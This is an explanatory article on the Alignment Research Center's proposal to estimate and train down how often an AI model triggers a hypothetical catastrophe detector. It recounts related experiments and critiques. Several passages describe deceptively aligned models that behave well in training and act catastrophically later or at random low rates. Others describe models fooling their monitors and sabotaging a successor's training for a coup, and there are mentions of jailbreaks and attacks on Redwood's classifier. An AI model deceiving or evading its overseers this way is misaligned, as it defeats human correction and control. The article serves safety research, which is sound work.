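# Catastrophe detectors in the Alignment Research Center's work on tail risk

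## The proposal: estimate how often a model would trigger a catastrophe detector

A catastrophe detector is a hypothetical program that checks whether an action proposed by an AI system would cause large-scale harm. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that works on aligning future AI systems with human interests, uses the idea in its research on tail risk, the risk from events so rare that ordinary testing is unlikely to turn up even one. ARC does not know how to build a detector that meets its requirements. It assumes one exists so that it can study how a developer could estimate how often a model would trigger the detector, and then train the model until it almost never does.

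Developers usually train machine learning systems to perform well on average. A model can do very well by that measure and still do something disastrous on one input in many millions, because such a rare failure barely changes the average. In September 2024, Mark Xu, a researcher at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), set out the proposal at length in *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks*.

### An engineering assistant and its detector

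Xu imagines a powerful AI engineering assistant, M. A user gives it a project description, x, and it returns a suggested action, M(x). The assistant should help with all sorts of projects, but it must never suggest something like building a doomsday device. The detector, C, takes the suggested action and outputs 1 if the action would cause large-scale harm and 0 otherwise.

In this scenario, Xu uses "catastrophic" only for behaviour that must never occur in the real world, such as destroying all life on Earth. A self-driving car hitting a pedestrian is undesirable, but not catastrophic in this sense. A catastrophic input is one that would lead the model to catastrophic behaviour. The definition is narrow because developers can find and correct ordinary errors after release, but must prevent a catastrophe before it first occurs.

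The last ingredient is D, a probability distribution over project descriptions. It specifies which requests the assistant might receive and how likely each one is. With D in place, the quantity of interest is

P( C(M(x)) = 1 ), for x drawn from D.

The trigger probability is the chance that a project description drawn from D leads M to suggest an action that C flags. It depends on both M and D, so a figure for it means little unless we know what D is. For example, the same assistant might set off the detector once in a trillion ordinary bridge and software projects, but once in ten thousand requests from people trying to provoke it.

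To keep the notation light, Xu leaves the project description out of what C sees, though a developer might want to include it because whether an action does harm can depend on the request behind it (a demolition plan is fine for an empty building). A larger simplification is to assume that C has a reasonable chance of catching every catastrophe and that a useful M could exist that never triggers C. Xu also assumes that developers can use C during training but cannot practically run it on every output afterwards. Otherwise C could simply veto each bad suggestion, and there would be much less to discuss. Xu adds that blocking M's output might itself be catastrophic in a high-stakes moment with no safe fallback action.

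### Why testing misses rare failures

The direct way to measure the trigger probability is to draw project descriptions from D, run M on each, pass the results to C and count the alarms. Suppose the true rate is one in a billion and the developer can do 10,000 runs. The expected number of alarms is 0.00001, so the developer would see no alarms about 99,999 times out of 100,000. The result would be almost exactly the same if the true rate were one in a trillion, or zero. Seeing no alarms in 10,000 runs shows, at 95% confidence, only that the rate is below roughly 3 in 10,000, which is 300,000 times the rate in the example. To measure a one-in-a-billion rate to within about 10%, the developer would need around a hundred alarms, and therefore around 100 billion runs.

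Whether a one-in-a-billion probability matters depends on how much people use the system. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues point out that when people query models billions of times a day, even rare worst-case behaviours will occur. They study the randomness in a model's outputs, which safety tests tend to ignore in favour of searching for bad inputs, but the same arithmetic applies to trigger probabilities. An assistant with a one-in-a-billion trigger probability and a billion requests a day would suggest a catastrophic action about once a day.

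Sampling also cannot guide training to reduce very low rates. Suppose the developer adjusts M and the true rate falls from one in a billion to one in ten billion. Both versions of the model will almost certainly trigger the detector zero times in 10,000 samples, so the test cannot show that the change helped.

Adversarial training improves on blind sampling. A red team, a group of people or programs that deliberately attack the model, searches for catastrophic inputs, and the developer trains M on them until they no longer cause catastrophic behavior. Xu describes several ways in which the resulting model could still fail. Users may accidentally enter inputs the red team never thought of. Some users will search for such inputs deliberately, with more resources than the red team had; people often jailbreak AI systems (get past their safeguards with crafted prompts) shortly after release. An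 intelligent model may also behave well on purpose whenever it suspects that it is in training. These problems share a common limitation of adversarial training, which can only act on catastrophic inputs that somebody has found. Once such inputs are rare enough, the red team lacks the resources to find even one, and its failure to find any doesn't show whether the model is safe.

To get around this, Xu treats the red team as a distribution D, meaning a process that produces inputs with certain probabilities, rather than as a search for particular inputs. For example, the red team might use a language model to write hostile project descriptions from random starting points. Each description has some chance of being catastrophic, perhaps one in a billion, even if none of the million written so far was. If developers could work out that chance from the internal structure of M and C, they could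 train M to reduce it without having an example of the failure.

The gain depends on D being broad enough to give some probability, however small, to catastrophic inputs that the red team hasn't already tried. As a counterexample, Xu considers a distribution that covers only a finite list of inputs. Running every input on the list gives the exact trigger probability, but if none of them is catastrophic, that probability is zero and nobody has learned anything new.

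Xu considers deceptive alignment particularly dangerous. A deceptively aligned system has harmful aims but pretends to be benign while it believes it is being trained or tested. A deceptively aligned engineering assistant would avoid suggesting a doomsday device throughout training, then look for a chance to suggest one once its suggestions had real effects. More red-teaming of the usual kind may not help much, because a sufficiently advanced system could keep pretending through a great deal of it. Xu hopes that even a very good deceiver will occasionally mistake a test for the real thing, giving it a tiny trigger probability that is still higher than an honest model's.

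A system could also get through training undetected even if it couldn't tell tests from real use. Xu observes that an AI typically spends more time deployed than in training, so it could act on its aims at random, at a constant low rate. Suppose a model acts catastrophically in one of every billion suggestions, on average. If training involves ten million suggestions, the chance that it does so during training is about 1%. Over ten billion suggestions in deployment, it would do so around ten times.

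### The training loop

Measuring the trigger probability would already be useful as a warning, but ARC wants to train against it. Eric Neyman, also of ARC, gives the recipe in its shortest form in the Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025). The developer first builds C, which may run for much longer than M does. Training then consists of two opposed adjustments, made at the same time. One changes D so as to raise the trigger probability. The other changes M so as to lower it. (Neyman writes the quantity as the expected value of C(M(x)), which is the same number, because C only ever outputs 0 or 1.)

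For the engineering assistant, the loop might run as follows, with invented figures. At first D produces ordinary project descriptions, and the estimated trigger probability is one in a trillion. An optimiser adjusts D to raise the estimate, and D shifts towards projects in which the assistant would control a remote industrial plant without supervision. The estimate rises to one in ten million. The developer then adjusts M's parameters to lower the estimate for this kind of project, even though nobody has yet seen a catastrophic suggestion and the developer may not know which exact wording would produce one. The optimiser searches for another region where M is weak, the developer adjusts M again, and the process continues until the optimiser can no longer find a distribution with an unacceptably high estimate.

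The attacker has an easier job than in ordinary adversarial training. It only has to describe a distribution of inputs on which the model is somewhat more likely to go wrong, rather than produce a specific input on which it does. The distribution can even include inputs that nobody can currently generate, such as the factors of a number too large for today's computers to factor.

An earlier description of the scheme, in the comments under a 2023 Alignment Research Center hiring post, gives more detail. D can be a neural network that starts as a language model asked to write cases in which M behaves badly, and is then fine-tuned to raise the probability of catastrophe. M is trained by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts each parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the logarithm of the estimated probability. On a logarithmic scale, a fall from one in a billion to one in ten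 billion counts for as much as a fall from one in ten to one in a hundred, so the training signal does not fade as failures become rarer. The method requires a differentiable estimator, meaning that one can calculate how the estimate responds to a small change in each of M's parameters. The commenter thought this would hold, since it was true of the examples ARC had considered. If it does, the training loop could in principle bring error rates far below one divided by the number of training examples, which is about the point where training on concrete examples stops providing information.

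Neyman calls the scheme a fine starting point but not a complete plan. A model smarter than C might learn to fool it, and it is unclear how to compute the trigger probability efficiently enough for the loop to work. Sampling is too slow because, with a trigger probability of one in a billion, each adjustment would take about a billion runs of M and C to expect one alarm. A training process with 100,000 adjustments would take 100 trillion runs.

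### How the idea developed

The proposal is older than Xu's post. Xu relates it to relaxed adversarial training, an existing proposal to loosen the requirement that the attacker find a real catastrophic input, and expects ARC's estimation methods to be one way to do this. ARC came to the proposal through *Formalizing the Presumption of Independence*, which studies how to make reasonable estimates of mathematical quantities whose values nobody can prove. The paper briefly mentions avoiding catastrophic failures as a possible application and warns that this would not be straightforward.

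A reader complained about that brevity in June 2023, when the Alignment Research Center advertised for theoretical researchers. They commented that the paper had not convinced them its open problems were useful ones, and that its potential applications to machine learning appeared only briefly, in the final appendix. A member of the team replied, apparently Paul Christiano, who led the theory group at the time. He described a case in which one has "a trusted specification C for catastrophic behavior" and wants to train a model never to violate it. He suggested that C might come from a weaker, trusted model that can recognise bad behaviour if it has enough time, or from a solution to ARC's main problem of those years, eliciting latent knowledge, which means getting an AI system to report honestly what it internally believes. The commenter considered adversarial training a significantly more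 straightforward use of ARC's estimators than eliciting latent knowledge, but admitted to having thought about it in less detail.

Xu published the full treatment on 13 September 2024, reporting joint research with seven colleagues, including Neyman. It is the only one of ARC's main statements of the idea that Xu wrote. A month later, Gabriel Wu published an experimental companion, ARC's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*, based on joint work with Jacob Hilton. The slides for *Estimating Rare Language Model Outputs*, a talk on that work, label Wu's post "empirical" and Xu's "theoretical/philosophical".

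Xu's 2024 post was mostly about why tail risk matters and how it might be estimated. Neyman's November 2025 restatement uses the training loop mainly to motivate a more concrete goal, which is to estimate the average output of a neural network more efficiently than random sampling can. This goal applies to far more than catastrophes, and ARC had reorganised its research around it during 2025.

In June 2026 Michael Winer described the current version in the Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, which gives Winer's personal views rather than the organisation's. Winer's plan starts earlier, during training. Researchers would detect structure as it forms inside the network, use it to improve an estimator of the model's behaviour, estimate the probability of catastrophic failure, and then optimise the model against that estimate. As in 2024, the attraction is that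 this requires no examples of the model behaving catastrophically. Besides doomsday devices, Winer's notion of catastrophe includes indirect harm, such as a model sabotaging its successor's training so that the successor can stage a coup. Christiano, who had left ARC by April 2024, returned in 2026 as executive director to advance this research agenda.

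## What the detector must do, and whether one could be built

The training loop lowers the rate at which M triggers C, so it only makes M safer if C is a good stand-in for catastrophe. In an appendix to the 2024 Alignment Research Center post, Xu spells out the two assumptions about C:

- C has a reasonable chance of catching every output of M that people would count as a catastrophe.
- Developers can find a useful M that almost never triggers C.

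Each assumption rules out a trivial detector. A program that always outputs 0 would never interfere with a useful M but would catch no catastrophes, while one that always outputs 1 would catch them all but leave no useful M. Neither assumption requires C to be accurate in the ordinary sense, and "a reasonable chance" allows a detector that misses nearly all catastrophes.

ARC does not know how to build such a detector, and Xu says that it has not made the problem a priority. ARC thinks it is more likely to fail at estimating tiny probabilities than at finding a specification of catastrophe worth estimating, though Xu does not argue for this at length. Others at ARC have since described the gap in similar terms. In *Low probability estimation*, a talk on ARC's research, Hilton (2025) said that solving the estimation problem would still leave open how to define the catastrophe. Winer said in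 2026 that the most neglected part of ARC's agenda was the choice of what to align a model to.

### A weaker model with more time

ARC's default idea is to have a weaker AI system, which the developers trust, examine what the stronger M proposes. Suppose M returns plans for a chemical plant. The weaker model could spend far longer on the plans than M did and go through them section by section. It could ask M what a particular valve is for, then check the answer against M's other answers. It could run experiments to test M's claims and look for side effects. If it still didn't understand some part, it could flag that part as potentially catastrophic as a precaution. Neyman suggests organising copies of GPT-5, OpenAI's 2025 language model, into a system that carefully investigates whether M is doing anything suspicious.

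David Matolcsi (2025) writes in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* that ARC thought somebody might build a slow, trustworthy C along these lines, but mostly hoped to use the assumption as an intermediate step and drop it later. Matolcsi worked at ARC until January 2025 and left very sceptical of its plans, but ARC's *Obstacles in ARC's research agenda* recommends his critique to readers.

Matolcsi also raises two doubts about the construction. It is unclear how much smarter a model can get just by thinking for longer, and a developer who trusts a model to answer one question may have less reason to trust thousands of copies debating one another for weeks. Matolcsi remembers a vague proposal for checking this, which ARC did not discuss much.

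### Missed catastrophes and false alarms

If M is much smarter than the weaker model, it may propose a catastrophe that the weaker model doesn't recognise. Xu thinks it matters a great deal whether the weaker model has a slim chance of recognising it or none. If there is a slim chance, the trigger probability will be a poor guide to how often M acts catastrophically, but a deceptive M will still trigger C more often than an honest one. If there is none, a deceptive M that knows this can act catastrophically while looking benign. In Xu's example of an AI guarding a diamond, even a robber skilled at tampering with the sensors might get caught one time in a trillion, and training could use that probability without any examples of sophisticated tampering.

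The weaker model may also flag harmless actions. Slightly altering a picture can make an image classifier mislabel it, and some harmless engineering plans might cause similar errors in the weaker model. If an honest M produces such plans more often than a deceptive M slips up during training, the alarms will not distinguish the two.

A rough formula puts the two failures together. Let q be the rate at which M acts catastrophically on D, r the share of those catastrophes that C catches, and f the rate at which C raises false alarms. Then

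trigger probability ≈ q × r + f.

An honest model has a q of practically zero, so it triggers C at rate f. Suppose a deceptive model acts catastrophically on one in a billion inputs, so its q is 10⁻⁹. The table compares the two models for four hypothetical detectors.

| Share caught (r) | False-alarm rate (f) | Honest model triggers C | Deceptive model triggers C | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁴⁰ | 10⁻⁴⁰ | 10⁻¹⁵ | 10²⁵ |
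| 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻¹² | 10⁻¹² | 1.001 × 10⁻¹² | 1.001 |
| 10⁻² | 10⁻¹² | 10⁻¹² | 1.1 × 10⁻¹¹ | 11 |
| 10⁻² | 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻⁹ | 1.01 × 10⁻⁹ | 1.01 |

The detector in the first row misses 999,999 catastrophes out of a million but still separates the two models easily because it almost never raises a false alarm. Its false-alarm rate comes from an example of Xu's in which C flags an action only if it is "too large" in 20 directions at once. If each of these has an independent 1% probability, the probability of all 20 is 10⁻⁴⁰. The detector in the second row catches the same share of catastrophes, but a developer would have to measure a one-in-a-trillion probability to better than one part in a thousand to tell the two models apart. The last two rows show why conservative flagging is risky. It helps if it raises r a lot and f only a little, but a weaker model that flags whatever it can't interpret may well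 raise both.

Xu expects honest models to have a very low q because catastrophic actions are complex and a system is unlikely to take one by accident. The argument is plausible for doomsday devices, but it gives no reason to expect a low f, since a quite simple feature of a harmless plan might set off the detector.

The developer wants training to lower the trigger probability by reducing q, but training can also lower it by reducing r, which happens when M's catastrophes become harder to recognise. In a forum discussion of Xu's post, a commenter asked whether C would therefore have to withstand optimisation against it, as a monitor would. Someone replying from ARC's side agreed that C would need to be reasonably robust, but suggested that a one-in-a-million chance of catching any particular catastrophe would be enough.

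The words "any particular" matter because C could do very well on average and still miss one kind of catastrophe every time. Suppose M could cause a catastrophe in a hundred different ways, and C always catches 99 of them but never the last. Training could remove the 99 and leave the last one untouched, while the estimate fell to the false-alarm rate. A detector that caught each of the hundred one time in a million would do far worse on average, but none of the hundred would be sure to evade it. The one-in-a-million chance would also have to hold for any new methods M developed during training, and the exchange leaves open how a developer could check that.

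### Redwood Research's injury classifier

The second assumption, that M can be useful while almost never triggering C, had a small-scale trial of sorts in 2022. Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, wanted a language model to write story continuations in which nobody gets injured, with injuries standing in for catastrophes. Given three sentences, the model proposed a fourth, and a classifier rejected any proposal it flagged as possibly involving an injury.

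Redwood set the classifier's threshold so conservatively that it rejected more than half of the proposed sentences. Only about 2.5% of the original data involved injuries, so most of the rejected sentences were presumably harmless. Even so, human raters preferred the unfiltered stories only about 51% of the time, where 50% would mean filtering made no difference.

That is somewhat encouraging for ARC, but Redwood's system could keep proposing sentences until one passed. ARC's M must produce an acceptable output on its first try almost every time, because in ARC's scenario C takes too much computation to run on every output after training. Redwood considered training the story model itself to this standard, but decided it was unnecessary because it expected to get filtering to work with almost no extra computation.

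The classifier also missed injuries, which remained in about 0.003% of the filtered sentences on ordinary prompts. Adversarial training brought the estimate to 0.002%, a change well within the uncertainty. It did make deliberate attacks harder, raising the time contractors with special rewriting tools took to find a failure from 13 minutes to 26. But after Redwood published its results, one of its researchers needed only about 40 minutes with the same tools to write a sentence in which a man's eyes explode and he dies instantly, and the classifier gave that sentence a 0.10% chance of containing an injury.

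The team later said its original announcement had been too positive. It had hoped for a system that never produced an injury, as far as anyone could tell, and had fallen well short. But it didn't consider the project a convincing negative result, since poor choices in the training process could explain the failure.

A reader tried the exploding-eyes passage on GPT-3, a much larger language model. GPT-3 missed the injury when asked about it directly, but found it when told to go through the passage step by step. This gives some support to the idea of giving a weaker model more time to think. But, as a Redwood researcher replied, the passage was an attack on one particular classifier, so a different model could be expected to catch it. A fairer test would attack GPT-3 with the same tools.

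For its next attempt, Redwood wanted a task in which causing a catastrophe takes skill. Its small classifier had often failed because it didn't understand that a sentence described an injury. A capable system should find it easier to avoid a catastrophe such as hacking into a data centre, because it only has to refrain. ARC has catastrophes of this kind in mind, so the second assumption may be easier to meet than Redwood's experience suggests. The first becomes harder to meet, because C has to recognise the skilled work of a model more capable than itself.

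### Turning catastrophe into a formal event

A detector made from a neural network appeals to ARC because it turns a vague idea into a definite event. Wu gives the example of buggy code, which nobody has a formula for. A developer can give M's output to GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, ask it to reason step by step about whether the code contains bugs, and count the event as having occurred if the answer ends with "yes". If D is also a neural network, one that turns random numbers into requests, the trigger probability is a well-defined mathematical quantity.

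The developer has defined the event by GPT-4's verdict, so if GPT-4 misses a bug, the code counts as fine. Formalising the event gives ARC's estimators something precise to work on, but C still has to identify catastrophes accurately.

Matolcsi doubts that formalising helps much, because a realistic agent may search the web or deal with people, and no formal statement can capture how they will respond. In a later post, *Low Probability Estimation*, Matolcsi considers the chance that ChatGPT ends a response with a death threat. If ChatGPT can use Google while writing, that chance depends partly on what is on the internet. Someone at ARC largely conceded the point in the comments under *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*. The only realistic application they had found that might avoid the problem had a formally defined input distribution and catastrophe, and they didn't find it especially compelling.

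By 2026 ARC had a more definite answer. According to a further comment, apparently by Christiano after his return to ARC, the organisation now wants to explain everything that happens inside a purely computational system. It would learn facts about the environment, such as that a calculator gives accurate results, from data, much as M does. Winer explains why ARC is comfortable with this. Training has heavily optimised M to look good to its developers, and quite possibly to fool them, whereas nothing has optimised nature in that way, leaving aside deliberately poisoned data. The argument seems stronger for calculators than for people, because an agent can influence people. The commenter felt good about the approach but said it had received less attention than the rest of the plan.

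### Mechanistic anomaly detection as a repair

If M is smarter than C, C may be inadequate however carefully it is built. ARC proposes to fix this with mechanistic anomaly detection, which flags outputs that look acceptable for a different internal reason than usual. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* introduces the idea with a diamond in a vault and an AI system that predicts what the security cameras will show. The system may predict a picture of the diamond because the diamond will still be there, or because someone will have tampered with the cameras. Similarly, Xu writes, an action may look benign to C because it is benign, or because M carefully chose it to look that way. ARC hopes to tell these cases apart by examining how M arrived at the action.

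Neyman outlines the procedure in a footnote. Developers first make C good enough that M can fool it only by thinking deliberately about how to do so. They then build a mechanistic explanation of why C(M(x)) is usually 0 on the training distribution. This gives them an anomaly detector, A(x), which outputs 1 when C(M(x)) is 0 for an unusual reason. Finally, they train M to minimise

E[ max{ C(M(x)), A(x) } ], for x drawn from D,

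and train D to maximise it. The maximum is 1 if either detector raises an alarm, so M does well only when C stays silent for the usual reason. If M hid a weapon in the chemical plant and C missed it, A should still notice that C's silence depended on M's planning how to get past it.

A is meant to raise r in the earlier formula for catastrophes that C cannot detect. It will also add false alarms to f, and Matolcsi expects many of them in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection*, another post in the same series. Suppose the AI guarding the vault has never encountered nanobots. A robber sends in a swarm of them, and the AI builds its own swarm to shoot them down. The diamond stays in place, but not for the usual reason, so A could raise a false alarm. Matolcsi expects false alarms even when a robber brings an unfamiliar type of drill. Others at ARC expected them only in more outlandish cases, but agreed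 that they would happen. The training loop could make the problem worse, because an optimiser adjusting D to raise the alarm rate would tend to favour harmless novelties.

ARC's idea for separating novelty from tampering is that tampering is fragile. If an honest guard carries out only half of its actions, the robber may get the diamond, but the cameras will still agree with one another. A tampering guard that carries out only half of its actions may leave one camera showing the diamond and another showing an empty vault. The test fails if the robber is tampering with the cameras too, since an honest guard that protected only half of them would also leave them disagreeing. ARC acknowledged this weakness and, by Matolcsi's account, had no solution.

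Matolcsi also questions whether a deceptive model's betrayal would look anomalous. Such a model behaves well in training because that serves its long-term aims, and it later turns on its developers because betrayal then serves those aims better. In a sense, it acts for the same reason both times. A definition of "the usual reason" narrow enough to exclude the betrayal might bring back the false alarms about drills and nanobots.

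It is also unclear whether a slow, reliable C would help in building A. Matolcsi compares a fast, strong chess program with an exhaustive search of every possible game. The two often choose the same move, but it is hard to imagine matching the program's internal activity to steps of the search, so the search gives little help in detecting when the program plays badly on purpose. If this is right, it is a problem for ARC, because Matolcsi recalls that most of its theoretical work at the time assumed a catastrophe detector.

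Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) tested existing techniques in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*. Some detectors worked very well on some tasks, but none was effective across all models and tasks. They thought the techniques might be good enough for low-stakes uses, but that high-stakes uses would probably need better detectors and better ways of evaluating them.

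Winer wrote in 2026 that the repair sounds sensible in English but that nobody has turned it into a mathematically well-defined conjecture, let alone found serious evidence for it. Many of Winer's colleagues remain optimistic, but the work is "mostly on the back burner" while ARC studies why models perform well in the first place. Winer lists mechanistic anomaly detection as an optional part of the plan. Without it, C alone would have to withstand M's attempts to fool it.

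## Estimating the trigger probability, and what ARC's experiments found

Even with a perfect C, a developer could not measure a very low trigger probability by sampling. Instead of sampling, ARC first assumes that C, like M, is a neural network, so running M and then C amounts to running a single larger network. The trigger probability is the average output of that network over D, and an estimator can use the internals of both M and C.

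### Replacing samples with structure

In the 2025 Alignment Research Center post, Neyman gives an example of how knowing the internals could help. Suppose researchers inspect C and find that it outputs 1 only when three conditions all hold. They also learn from M and D that the conditions are independent and that each holds for one input in a million. The trigger probability is then 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶, or 10⁻¹⁸. Direct sampling would need around 10¹⁸ runs to produce a single alarm, but measuring the three conditions separately takes only about a million runs each.

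Three million runs would give only a rough estimate, since each condition would occur about once. A hundred times as many would estimate each condition's probability to within about 10%, and would still be negligible compared with 10¹⁸. This shortcut relies on the conditions being independent. If they tend to occur together, the true rate could be far higher.

Neyman doesn't expect real networks to divide so neatly into simple parts. ARC expects their structure to be too complicated for a person to follow, so it wants an explanation in some formal language, perhaps as long as the network's list of parameters, and an algorithm that turns the explanation into an estimate. Most research on the internals of neural networks aims instead for a partial explanation that people can understand.

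### Modelling the network layer by layer

The 2024 Alignment Research Center post describes a general method for estimating the trigger probability. A neural network computes in layers, each of which turns one list of numbers, the activations, into another. When the input is drawn at random from D, the activations at each layer follow a probability distribution. The method computes an approximate description of each layer's distribution from the previous layer's, without running the network on any particular input.

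In the simplest version, the description is a multivariate Gaussian, a bell curve in many dimensions, defined by the average of each activation and the covariance of each pair. The estimator starts with a Gaussian for the inputs. It computes the next layer's averages and covariances, replaces that layer's true distribution with the Gaussian that shares them, and repeats this step until it reaches the output of C. The estimate is the probability that the final description gives to a 1. ARC's training loop could use this estimate without any samples, with the input Gaussian as D.

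Xu considers the framework fundamentally flawed, and illustrates this with an example from Thomas Read. Let h be a complicated function that returns 1 for half of all inputs and 0 for the rest, with no pattern the estimator can detect. The network's first layer computes h(x) and passes it on with x. The second layer computes h(x) again and outputs 1 if the two values match. They always match, so the true probability of outputting 1 is 1. But by the second layer the estimator no longer has the information that the first value came from h(x), so it treats the two values as independent coin flips and returns 0.5. If the network made twenty such comparisons, each with a different function, and output 1 only if all of them matched, the estimate would be about one in a million, while the true probability would still be 1.

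An estimator could avoid the mistake by using the fact that both layers do the same calculation, but it would then have to model all the layers together. According to Xu, if the joint description includes combinations of activations that no input could produce, a network that checks its own activations for consistency will seem to fail checks that it always passes. If the description excludes all such combinations, it corresponds to some real distribution of inputs, and it can give a catastrophe a positive probability only if a catastrophic input exists. But finding out whether one exists may be computationally infeasible, and a sensible estimate should be able to reflect that doubt. Xu suggests working with summary properties, such as averages and covariances, without requiring that any actual distribution has them.

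A commenter on Xu's post asked whether such methods could handle a detector that reasons at length in text, as a weaker model with extra time to think presumably would. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token takes a full pass through the network followed by an abrupt choice. With 100 layers and 10,000 tokens of reasoning, the estimator would have to work through a million steps. The commenter doubted that it could ever show that the reasoning, after raising some warning signs, always concludes that there is no catastrophe. Someone replying from ARC's side agreed that there was a gap but thought it was probably not that bad. They argued that estimating through even one pass would already require dealing with the abstract concepts a network uses, and that written reasoning would require something similar. The reply is a guess about relative difficulty,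 and nobody has demonstrated either step on a capable model.

### Wu and Hilton's experiment

ARC's first experimental test used much simpler events than catastrophes. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) had small language models with one, two and four layers predict the next token after a random input. The catastrophe detector C was replaced by a check that outputs 1 if the model predicts one target token and 0 if it predicts any of the other 48,000 or so.

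Wu and Hilton drew inputs from eight distributions, including strings of hexadecimal characters, fragments of Python code, English words and Spanish words. They drew each token independently of the others, so the inputs looked like scrambled text. For each model and distribution, they ran 2³² random inputs, about 4.3 billion, to find the true probabilities, then picked up to 256 target tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. The figures for the rarest targets are rough, because an event with probability 10⁻⁹ occurs only about four times in 4.3 billion runs. Each estimation method had a budget of about 2¹⁶ runs, or 65,536, in which even the most common targets would appear less than once on average.

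Two of the four methods use importance sampling, which draws inputs from a different distribution that makes the rare event more common and then corrects for the change. Suppose an altered distribution produces the target 10 times in 1,000 runs, and each of those 10 inputs was a million times less likely under D. Each one then counts as a millionth of an occurrence, so the estimate is 10 × 10⁻⁶ / 1,000, or 10⁻⁸.

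- Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling (ITGIS) calculates how much each possible token, at each position, would tend to raise the model's score for the target. It makes the helpful tokens more likely but still chooses each position independently.
- Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling (MHIS) takes a random walk through whole inputs, changing one token at a time and favouring inputs that score highly for the target. It can therefore exploit combinations of tokens. Wu and Hilton adapted its steps from an algorithm for finding jailbreaks.

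The other two methods use activation extrapolation. They run the model on ordinary random inputs, fit a distribution to its internal values, and estimate the probability of the target from the distribution's tail.

- Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD) splits the model's final activations into two parts, one along a direction that matters for the target and one containing everything else. It treats the parts as independent and combines every first part with every second part, which turns 65,536 real samples into 4.3 billion synthetic ones.
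- Gaussian Logit Difference (GLD) is a simple baseline. It records how far the target's score falls short of the highest score, fits a bell curve to the gap, and estimates how often the gap would close.

QLD applies what ARC calls the presumption of independence, which means treating quantities as independent until some structure is found that links them. In an ideal case, where the two parts are independent and contribute equally, QLD needs about 10,000 samples to detect an event with probability 10⁻⁸, while ordinary sampling needs 100 million. If only one part matters, QLD needs as many samples as ordinary sampling.

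Wu and Hilton scored the methods with a version of the Itakura–Saito loss. For a true probability p and an estimate q, the loss is

p/q − ln(p/q) − 1.

A perfect estimate scores 0. If the truth is 10⁻⁶ and the estimate is 10⁻⁷, the ratio p/q is 10 and the loss is 10 − 2.30 − 1 = 6.70. If the estimate is 10⁻⁵, the ratio is 0.1 and the loss is 0.1 + 2.30 − 1 = 1.40. An estimate that is ten times too low gets a much larger loss than one that is ten times too high, which seems right for a safety test. A footnote in the Alignment Research Center's blog summary swaps p and q, which would reverse the penalties. Only the paper's order rewards honest estimates, because under it the best single guess for a group of tokens is their average probability.

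The loss is infinite for an estimate of zero, so Wu and Hilton passed each method's outputs through a fitted curve before scoring them. They used the best constant guess as a stand-in for ordinary sampling. The table gives the average loss over the eight distributions.

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant guess | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| GLD (activation extrapolation) | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
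| QLD (activation extrapolation) | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| ITGIS (importance sampling) | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| MHIS (importance sampling) | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

Both importance sampling methods beat QLD at every size, and GLD barely improved on a constant. Wu and Hilton also report squared errors on a logarithmic scale, which are easier to interpret. On the four-layer model, the typical error was a factor of about 14 for the constant, 9 for QLD and 5 for MHIS, so even the best method was not very precise.

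Results varied a lot around the averages. QLD did better than MHIS on Spanish words at all three model sizes, but on hexadecimal strings in the four-layer model it scored 2.43, close to the constant's 2.48. Its average also got worse as the models grew, which is discouraging for a method meant for much larger ones. With more samples, its performance improved and then levelled off, still behind importance sampling. Wu and Hilton conclude that the independence assumption was at fault, since extra samples should have removed the other main source of error.

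### What the result means for ARC's proposal

Importance sampling performed best in ARC's experiments, but it has to find inputs that trigger C, and if it finds none, its estimate is zero. Training M to lower such an estimate is therefore essentially adversarial training, whereas ARC most wants a new way to make failures rarer. A good version of activation extrapolation could offer one, because it doesn't need a triggering input.

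Wu and Hilton give a theoretical case in which searching for inputs must fail. Suppose a model uses the SHA-256 hash function to scramble its input into a 256-bit string. Nobody can feasibly find an input that gives a particular string, so importance sampling would return zero. But anyone who knows that the function behaves like a random one can estimate the probability of that string as 2⁻²⁵⁶, or about 10⁻⁷⁷. A deceptive model triggered only by a signal nobody can forge would present a similar problem.

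The example proves that importance sampling can lose, but it didn't lose in the experiment. Asked about the paper on a forum, Matolcsi called it nice work but a negative result for ARC's agenda, because the method inspired by ARC's ideas did worse than the baseline. Matolcsi added that these were only first experiments and not conclusive. That seems fair. All the target tokens were common enough to appear in 4.3 billion random runs, so the experiment never reached the cases where a search is hopeless. But the importance sampling methods were fairly simple, and ARC acknowledges in its summary that more advanced ones, which it did not try, might have done better still.

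### Importance sampling on larger models

Angell and colleagues have since applied importance sampling to models with up to 14 billion parameters and to outputs that are actually harmful, but they estimate a different probability. Wu and Hilton varied the input and had the model always choose its top-scoring token, whereas Angell and colleagues hold one query fixed and estimate how often the model's randomly sampled responses to it are harmful. For the engineering assistant, this would be the chance that a particular project description leads to a catastrophic suggestion, and it would not depend on D.

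Their counterpart to C is a language model acting as a judge. For 313 harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark, they used the benchmark's fine-tuned judge and counted a response as harmful if it scored at least 0.75 out of 1. For two other faults, sycophancy and hallucination, they used OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B and counted a response if it scored at least 50 out of 100 both for showing the fault and for coherence.

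To produce enough harmful responses, they built unsafe versions of each model by steering it, which means adding a vector to its activations that pushes it towards unsafe behaviour. They sampled responses from the unsafe versions and reweighted each one by how likely the original model was to write it. This method matched the results of ordinary sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around 10⁻⁴.

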